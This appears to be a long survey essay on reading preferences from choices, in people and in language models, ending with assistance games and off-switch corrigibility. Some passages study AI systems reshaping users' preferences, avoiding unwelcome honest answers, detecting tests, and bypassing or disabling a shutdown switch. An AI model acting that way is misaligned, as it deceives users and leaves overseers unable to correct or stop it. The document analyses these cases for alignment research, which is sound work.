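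Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls testing this idea with colleagues around 2000. People repeated the same decisions for real money, sometimes in a market, and often kept violating expected utility theory. The Amsterdam experiment gives another reason for doubt. After people traded bottles of wine with each other, their prices moved closer to those of their trading partners. They might have learned something about the wine, but if each person had been discovering her own taste, there would be no particular reason for her prices to move closer to her partners' prices.

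The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's method as well. Plott wanted psychology to explain only people's deviations from rational choice, as if rational choice needed no explanation. Kahneman compared this to studying optical illusions separately from accurate vision. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that the brain uses blur to judge distance. The same cue often helps it judge distances correctly. Similarly, whatever leads a student to overprice a long shot may also lead him to price a safe bet sensibly.

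Yet in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had written something similar to Plott's view, that people normally correct inconsistent preferences when they notice them. They gave no evidence for this. The interviews about the bets support it only partly. Nine of the 11 students did change an answer, but an experimenter was pressing them to, and she couldn't tell them which answer to change.

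### Keeping the choices that never conflict

One response is to give up on finding a complete ranking and keep only the part that people's choices agree on. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed this in "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009). They describe each choice by the menu and by what they call ancillary conditions, meaning features of the situation that can affect the choice but shouldn't affect how good the options are. The order of the questions is an example. Their rule is:

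> X is unambiguously better than Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available, under any ancillary condition.

This relation cannot form a cycle. Suppose A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A. Offered all three, she would have to choose one, but under the rule, she never chooses an option when a better one is on the menu. So any finite menu has at least one option with no unambiguously better alternative on it, and an adviser can always recommend something.

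Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves some pairs of options unranked. The student in the transcript would keep the long shot if the experimenter offered him 450 points for it, and would give up the safe bet for the same 450 points, yet he chose the safe bet over the long shot. His answers form a circle, so any choice he makes when all three options are available will contradict one of them, and the rule then leaves that pair unranked. Similarly, if a woman would buy a keyboard for $30 after thinking of a high number but refuse it at that price after thinking of a low one, the rule doesn't rank the keyboard against the money. It ranks the fewest options for people whose choices depend most on the situation, who may be the ones who most need advice.

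Bernheim and Rangel fill some of the gaps by leaving out choices that people made under a misunderstanding. American visitors to London sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. We don't conclude that they wanted to be hit, because we know where they looked, and that is independent evidence of a mistake. It is harder to justify leaving out what someone chose when she was tired, drunk or in love. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences alone can't determine which conditions to treat as ancillary, so someone has to make that judgment on other grounds.

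### Removing the mistakes

Other economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without her errors, and treat that as her real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell interferes with its choices. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent works or shown that there is one.

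Infante and colleagues describe a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. He knows what cake tastes like and what it does to his waistline. Perfect reasoning wouldn't change his feelings, so the cake might still tempt him more when it was closer, and his preference might still depend on the layout. An economist who says that the man "really" prefers fruit therefore hasn't found an error in his thinking. The visitor in London, by contrast, would choose differently if she knew where the traffic was.

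Kahneman disagreed in an exchange of emails that Sugden published. He thought people often know which of their choices better express their "true self", and many would say that this self saves more and eats fewer sweets than they do. In one of his examples, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost their ticket. Many say they wouldn't buy another, but that they would still buy a ticket if they had lost the same amount in cash instead. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about the lost ticket and then the lost cash, people often changed their minds and chose to buy a ticket in both cases. When they asked in the opposite order, people chose to buy one in both cases from the start. Kahneman took this to mean that people themselves regard one answer as better.

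The observation was informal, but it is the right kind of evidence because it relies on people's own judgments about their choices. Kahneman admitted that people can't always make these judgments. When they see that they chose one medical programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the opposite one when they were described as lives lost, they are often "dumbfounded" and can't say which choice reflects their real preference. Sugden doubts that people's judgments about their true selves are any more stable than their choices. A dieter may feel most like herself when planning a week of salads, but feel differently at a friend's birthday dinner.

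*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It treats rationality as a standard of coherence among a person's attitudes, which doesn't require a rational process inside her. We can correct the grammar of a sentence without supposing that a grammarian lives inside the speaker. This answers the complaint about psychology, but a standard of coherence usually allows more than one correction. The student with the bets could become coherent by lowering his price for the long shot, raising his price for the safe bet or changing his choice.

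### What a better-informed person would want

Philosophers have a related idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference makes someone's life better, but several philosophers defend refined versions of the view. The best-known versions ask what people would want under better conditions:

- **Richard Brandt** (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy.
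- **John Harsanyi** (1977) distinguished someone's manifest preferences from her true ones, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well.
- **Peter Railton** (1986) asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew, he would want himself to want water.

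Railton's version is based on what a fully informed Lonnie would want for the real Lonnie, rather than for himself. This avoids the problem that a fully informed Lonnie has no use for a medical test, because he already knows the result. He would still want the real Lonnie to have one.

These accounts work well when one missing fact explains the choice, as it does for Lonnie and for Romeo in the tomb. They are less clear when learning the missing information would change the person. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a vivid enough awareness of what goes on in other people's digestive systems might put someone off dining with friends, but that doesn't give her a reason to stay at home. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could fully appreciate every life open to them. To know what it is like to be a contented nun who has never lived any other way, a person would have to forget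 the other lives she had sampled. If she tried the lives one after another, her judgement of them might depend on the order.

Edelman and colleagues raise the same objection here as they do to ancillary conditions: an outsider has to decide what "full information" includes. Such preferences are also hard to infer in practice, because nobody has ever observed a fully informed person making a choice. An observer can only predict what such a person would choose, using a theory of how facts change people's minds.

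### Scrolling against one's own wishes

Social media companies decide what to show users mostly by predicting what those users will click on, share or reply to, which treats engagement as a revealed preference. But many users say they regret the time they spend on social media.

In "The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post. If the post appeals to that self, the user keeps scrolling, whatever her reflective self thinks. If not, the reflective self judges whether the next post is likely to be worth her time. The platform in their model is designed only to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

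To illustrate the problem with a simplified model and invented numbers, suppose a feed has five posts each day that a user's reflective self values at 2 each, after allowing for her time. Every later post is worth −1. After the five good posts, her reflective self wants to stop, but each time her impulsive self keeps her there for another post with probability p. On average, she sees p/(1 − p) extra posts.

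| Feed | Good posts | p | Posts she sees | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Tempting | 5 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Very tempting | 5 | 0.95 | 24 | −9 |
| Rich | 14 | 0 | 14 | 28 |

She views the same average number of posts on the tempting feed as on the rich one, although the rich one is worth 28 times as much to her. If a platform changes the mild feed step by step to get more engagement, its figures will improve until her reflective self decides that opening the app is a mistake and she deletes it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this can happen suddenly, after every measure has been rising for a long time. Deleting an app is therefore better evidence of what the reflective self wants than another hour of scrolling.

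The model assumes that the reflective self's values are the ones that count. That makes it a form of purification, and Infante and colleagues would ask for evidence that such a self exists. One way to look for that evidence is to ask users directly.

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed about 800 Twitter users for "Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media" (2025). The users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. They then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

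| Share of political posts | Chosen by the algorithm | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that the algorithm had chosen, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. But they didn't prefer the political posts it chose, which also left them with a worse opinion of the other side. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, there was less anger and hostility, but the new order also tended to favour posts from the users' own political side.

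These results show that clicks and answers differ, and that using one or the other changes the feed a platform produces, but not that the answers are the real preferences. Answering a question about a post is a different task from scrolling past it, just as naming a price is different from choosing a bet, and some users may have answered as the kind of reader they would like to be. There is more reason to trust the answers when people also say that a post made them feel worse, because they are then reporting its effect on them as well as their taste.

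### When the system changes the preferences

A feed may also change what its users want. Someone who sees angry political posts every day for a year may come to enjoy them, and will then truthfully say she wants more. In "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an AI system can influence the preferences people use to judge it.

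They extend the Markov decision process by letting the reward function depend on the person's current preferences, θ. The same action in the same state earns r_θ(s, a), and the system's actions can change θ. A system trained on a person's feedback is then maximising

r_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + r_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + r_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

where each term uses the preferences she has at that moment. It can increase the total by giving her what she wants, or by turning her into someone who is easier to please. Nobody has to intend this, because the training rewards both equally.

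Suppose a video app can show a woman one of three kinds of programme for ten weeks, and she scores what she sees each week. If it shows news reports, she gives them 6 every week. If it shows clips of people quarrelling, she gives them 2 in the first week, but acquires a taste for them and gives them 9 every week after that. If it shows opera, she gives it 1 a week for eight weeks, then falls in love with it and gives it 10 in each of the last two.

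| What the app shows | Judged by her preferences at the start | Judged by her preferences each week | Judged by the preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | **60** | 60 | 60 |
| Quarrels | 20 | **83** | 90 |
| Opera | 10 | 28 | **100** |

A different programme is best under each standard. Judging by her preferences at the start protects her from manipulation, but it would also have kept her from learning to like opera. Applied to a seven-year-old, it would fix the child's tastes at that age. Judging week by week rewards the app for getting her hooked on quarrels. Judging by the preferences she ends up with justifies any change thorough enough that she approves of it afterwards.

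Making the system short-sighted helps somewhat. An app that maximises only this week's score will show her the news, which scores 6, rather than quarrels, which score 2, so she never acquires a taste for them. But a short-sighted system can still change someone by accident, and it can't help with anything whose benefits take time to appear, such as learning a language.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. One uses the preferences that the person would have developed without the system's influence, but it is hard to say what those are for a woman who would otherwise have used a competitor's app. Another allows the system to influence her only in ways that both her old and new preferences would endorse. That rules out the quarrels, which she originally scored far below the news, but it rules out the opera for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues found that every standard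 either permits influence that people might not want or is so restrictive that the system can do little for them.

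## Can an AI system's own preferences be read from its choices?

A chatbot asked to choose between two tasks will often make the same choice when asked again. A behaviourist would call this a preference if the system's choices form a consistent pattern, with few cycles (such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A), and if a ranking fitted to some of the choices predicts the rest. A mentalist also requires an internal state that evaluates the options and helps cause the choice. Evidence for such a state might be a ranking that affects the system's behaviour in other situations, or an internal signal that changes the choice when researchers alter it. Neither kind of evidence would show that the system feels anything.

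### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a consistent pattern in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome in a pair.

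To turn these probabilities into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The formula does the same job as Bradley–Terry, but allows a different amount of noise for each outcome.

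The choices became more coherent as models became more capable. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random. In more capable models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

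Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how models trade one good against another. They fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap/a), where the gap is the difference in b. With a = 0.2, for example, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of 10 to 1, and a gap of 0.28 gives 4 to 1.

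### Changing the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 of the same countries. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when they added a neutral midpoint.

Perhaps GPT-4o was indifferent and the four-point scale created the ranking, but an exchange rate of ten to one doesn't fit indifference, because someone who values all lives equally should save the larger number. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country when asked directly, so "No preference" could just be the answer it learned to give on this subject. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

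They also gave five models survey questions about values and changed only the format, for example by reversing the answer scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in surveys of people. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the effect of a neutral option depends on where researchers add it. Letting models answer neutrally about abstract values made their remaining answers match their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. But when the scenarios offered a neutral option, many models kept choosing "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the match disappeared.

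The order of the options matters too. When the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were a meaningless bias.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models and varied the task in which the question appeared. The models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. With a = 0.2, a change of only 0.18 in the utility gap would be enough to change an exchange rate by that much. Mazeika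 and colleagues had found stable utilities when they translated the questions or put software logs in front of them, but the logs had no bearing on the choice.

A defender of stable preferences can redescribe the options, as economists do for the woman who drinks tea before important meetings. Choosing a country for a news article and choosing one for a video script are different acts, and the script also requires the model to write as the user. But a ranking from one context may then be little help in predicting choices in another. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly concludes that several rankings predict choices better than one, based on choices under four wordings and both orders of the options.

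### What models say and what they do

If GPT-4o chooses a kayak in a test, it doesn't receive one, so the choice is hypothetical. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tried to get closer to real choices by comparing the principles that models state with what they choose in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that those scenarios are still hypothetical. They had each of 20 models start work on whatever it chose.

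In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Based on the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over one with a welcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time, other things being equal.

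Nearly every model's favourite questions led to the sort of essay models write when they are free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. But a language model wrote these questions, while the others came from Quora users. The study also found that models prefer well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

More capable models again produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles in the choices between questions. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for tasks from different occupations, and the latter was not statistically significant.

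Making a model do the task it chooses gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares which task it does. Paying people doesn't have this weakness, because experimenters already know that people want money. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, so the weakness doesn't affect their conclusion, but it would matter to a mentalist.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a test that matters more to a mentalist. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the utilities measure something that motivates a model, the model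 should write better when the prize is an outcome it ranks highly. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which prize each had been written for.

| Prompt for one entry | Prompt for the other entry | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks high | A prize the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
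| A harmful prize | No particular prize | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models could have written better, because they did when the prompt urged them to. They also responded when the prize was harmful. But developers train models to react to harm, so this doesn't show that they would respond to other prizes. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but the result is still evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a set of goals. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

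*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between options with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described the models' later behaviour substantially better than the models' own statements did. This is a good reason to rely on choices over statements, but both depend on the situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using tests of this kind to diagnose a trained system, not to show that it has a stable utility function whose satisfaction would make it better off.

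### Laboratories' own tests

Anthropic tests its Claude models' preferences and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's preferences between tasks and how it weighs its own welfare against the values it learned in training. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, Anthropic tested choices between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. Across its models, the best predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks involving more independent exploration.

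Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so it isn't surprising that models choose helpful, harmless tasks. A preference can come from training, just as upbringing shapes people's preferences. But a model would make the same choices if it only had a habit of picking tasks that resemble the ones its trainers rewarded.

*Model Welfare*, from the same summary, reports that the preferences Mythos Preview expressed correlated with internal signals for emotion concepts. This correlation is more relevant to a mentalist than the choices alone. However, Trhlik and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card reporting that preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

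A model's reports about itself can also change with what it has read. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that this later model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41 per cent, but put it at 15 to 35 per cent after reading internal documents and a draft of its own system card.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Developers mostly want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tested. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can predict this in a very favourable case. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and that it always chooses the best action according to its beliefs. The agent is also right about the effect of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer doesn't know the agent's model of how the world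 works, which determines what the agent expects when something changes.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure, and treatment A works for all of these patients while treatment B works for half. Suppose a new drug gives every patient good blood pressure. The observer has never seen how either treatment works on the other 60 per cent once their blood pressure is good, so the system could believe anything about how the treatments would affect them.

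| | Lowest success rate the system could expect | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Treatment B | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |

The system might think A is better by as much as 0.8 or B is better by as much as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In this example, he can be sure that it will choose A only if

P(good pressure and success, given A) + P(good pressure and failure, given B) > 1.

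Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 90 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the system would have to choose A. Prediction is therefore easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data. Watching the agent in several environments also helps.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent has learned a different goal from the one the observer assumes, and the observer doesn't know how the two goals are related. If the observer knows that the goals usually agree, he can still narrow down what the agent might prefer, but by less.

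They also prove that behaviour can't show whether an agent considers its decisions fair, if fairness means that the result would have been the same had the person affected belonged to another group. An observer of a language model is usually unsure about both its goal and its beliefs, so the goal is harder to infer than in the medical example.

### Running, changing and inspecting a model

Researchers can put every question to a model in a fresh conversation, which they can't do with a person. The students whose social security numbers influenced their prices may have stayed consistent by remembering their first answer. A model in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier answers, so any coherence among them must come from the model itself. Researchers can also test a model in as many environments as they like, although Wang and colleagues warn that recent models often detect when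 they are being tested.

Researchers can also change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks. They then searched each model's internal activity for a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many signals, that predicted those utilities. The directions they found also predicted the utilities of new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for one model and 0.94 for the other.

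In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they then changed the activity along this direction while the model chose between two tasks. They raised it for one task and lowered it for the other, and the chance of choosing the first task went from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, depending on which task they raised it for. Changing the activity in a random direction had no effect. Activity along this direction therefore predicts the choice and also helps cause it, which is the kind of evidence a mentalist asks for.

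It is less clear whose preferences the signal represents. When Gemma acted as its usual assistant character, the signal was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but when the researchers told it to play an evil character, the order reversed. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences behind all the characters, like those an actor keeps whatever role she plays, and found no clear sign of one. It may therefore make sense to ask what the assistant prefers, but not what the model prefers apart from any character.

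The signal also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference, such as whether a piece of text is the right thing to produce. The researchers found it by fitting the model's choices, so they had already assumed that the model chooses what it values. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's cake eater, the steering experiment would give the same result if the signal measured how much the model dislikes a task and the model chose whatever it disliked most.

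Examining a model's internals therefore reduces the ambiguity without removing it. It can provide evidence against the idea that the model picks tasks by a fixed habit unaffected by any evaluation. But to decide whether a high signal means liking or disliking, researchers need to know how it relates to other things in the model, such as the signals for emotion concepts, and they have to assume that those signals are labelled correctly.

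## What should an AI system do with the preferences it infers?

An assistant has only what a person does and says to infer her preferences from, and this always leaves some doubt about what she wants. It can't alter a signal inside her and see whether her choices change, as researchers can with a language model. Some researchers would therefore keep the assistant uncertain about her preferences, so that it has a reason to ask. Others would have it help only with what she is trying to do at the moment. A third group would stop using preferences as the target and instead hold the assistant to standards that suit its role.

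### A reward that only the person knows

If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue that a robot's goal should be to get people what they want. In the paper's model, called CIRL or an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, r(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the person's action, b is the robot's action and θ describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her.

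When a person and a robot share the same reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. Suppose paperclips are worth θ each to a woman, and staples are worth 1 − θ each. Her θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, but the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It watches her make two items, assuming she makes whatever she likes best, and then it makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

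| She makes | Value of her items | The robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Value of its items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

She loses 0.02 at first by making one of each, but gains 4.1 later. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way isn't always her best policy, so designers should expect people to break the assumption on purpose.

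### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

The robot also has a reason to let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan that may or may not be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait, so she can switch it off if she objects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot should therefore wait as long as the trouble of being told about the plan is worth less to her than the difference, 6 − 2 = 4.

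People sometimes decide wrongly, though. If the plan is good with probability p and she makes the wrong decision with probability e, then

value of waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e),
value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p).

Waiting is better than acting exactly when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong about the plan than the robot is. If the robot is 95 per cent sure of the plan, she has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for waiting to be better. If it is completely sure, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the person first signals her preference to the robot.

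A robot is sometimes right to act without waiting for a person's approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a machine more uncertain about people's preferences than the evidence justifies. Such a machine would accept correction more readily, but it would be bad at choosing which plans to propose.

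For years researchers could solve these games only when they had a few possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated builder finished 71 per cent of a house in 200 actions alone, and 80 per cent in 158 actions with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke off one block, it removed the others at that height.

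Chatbots can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might mean, estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. In a simulated kitchen, this method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask for clarification satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The users were simulated too, so the method still needs to be tested on real people.

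More capable models don't necessarily ask for clarification more often. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when set to reason for longer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model had to follow instructions about placing pieces. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 17 to 24 per cent of turns, and the later GPT-5.5 in 6 to 9 per cent.

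### When the machine is sure of something false

All of this depends on the machine having roughly the right model of the person. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how easily it can go wrong. A woman and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. She wants A, but the robot starts out only 30 per cent confident of that. She puts a block at the side, which she would certainly do if she wanted A and would do half the time if she wanted B. The robot's confidence in A rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 per cent, so it still thinks B is more likely and finishes B. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will finish B wherever she puts her block.

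The robot can solve this problem by treating her move as a message. If she had wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in one class of games. It relies on her choosing her moves with the robot in mind, which some people won't do, but Lazarski and Fisac argue that treating moves as messages makes the robot easier to redirect either way.

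A mistake in the program is harder to fix. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever anyone tells it. When θ is 1, the action's true value is −50. There is a 5 per cent chance of both the typing error and θ being 1, so the average loss from this outcome is 2.5, which exceeds the highest possible gain of 2.

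An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine assigns shutting down a value of 0. If the designers build the machine to obey the switch, people can ask for the safe action and then for a shutdown, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will bypass the switch if it can. Carey concludes that uncertainty makes a machine safe to correct only if it is uncertain about everything that might matter. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will respect shutdown requests, but only under conditions such as people never making them unnecessarily.

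Defenders of the approach have some replies. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve the game without assuming that the person is rational, although somebody still has to specify how she chooses. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot whose model leaves out something a person cares about, such as the baby asleep in the back seat, disobeys too often because her orders look like mistakes. A robot whose model includes too many things obeys more than it needs to, which is safer. They also suggest checking whether the robot would obey the first order it gets, as a robot that acts on the best-fitting preferences nearly always should. If it wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should simply obey.

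Even a machine with no such gap may stop being uncertain about people's preferences. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, a machine that has learned all it can about those preferences has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it may resist being switched off now. For the plan with a 0.6 chance of being good, waiting is worth 5.5 if the person decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time. If the machine could instead disable the switch, study her for a month and then be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, that would be worth 5.9, ignoring the delay.

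One answer is that such a machine would be right to ignore the switch, because she is better off if it does, provided that her true preferences are among the possibilities it considers and it learns about them correctly. Arbital accepts that this would be true of a machine with the right starting assumptions, but nobody knows how to write them down. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of their favourite colour. It has a reason to ask about the colour but no reason to stop. Uncertainty may still be useful, but the objection shows that it can't be the safeguard against a wrong model of people, and guarding against that is the main purpose of an off switch.

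A machine that stays uncertain needn't pick one explanation when several fit what someone has done, because it can ask a question to tell them apart. The neighbour can call across the street and ask whether the woman wants her umbrella. But her answer is also behaviour, and he has to assume that it reflects what she wants. If a machine assumed she was equally likely to choose what she wanted or its opposite, e would be 0.5. Waiting would then be worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1, less than the 2 for acting, so the machine would act without asking. CIRL therefore needs the normative assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

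### Helping with the task at hand

An AI system may not need to learn everything a person wants. Christiano distinguishes two aims in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Ambitious value learning aims to infer what a person wants overall, well enough that the system could go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Narrow value learning aims to infer what she is trying to do now and what she wants to avoid along the way, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. A narrow assistant may correct her mistakes, but only those she would recognise as mistakes.

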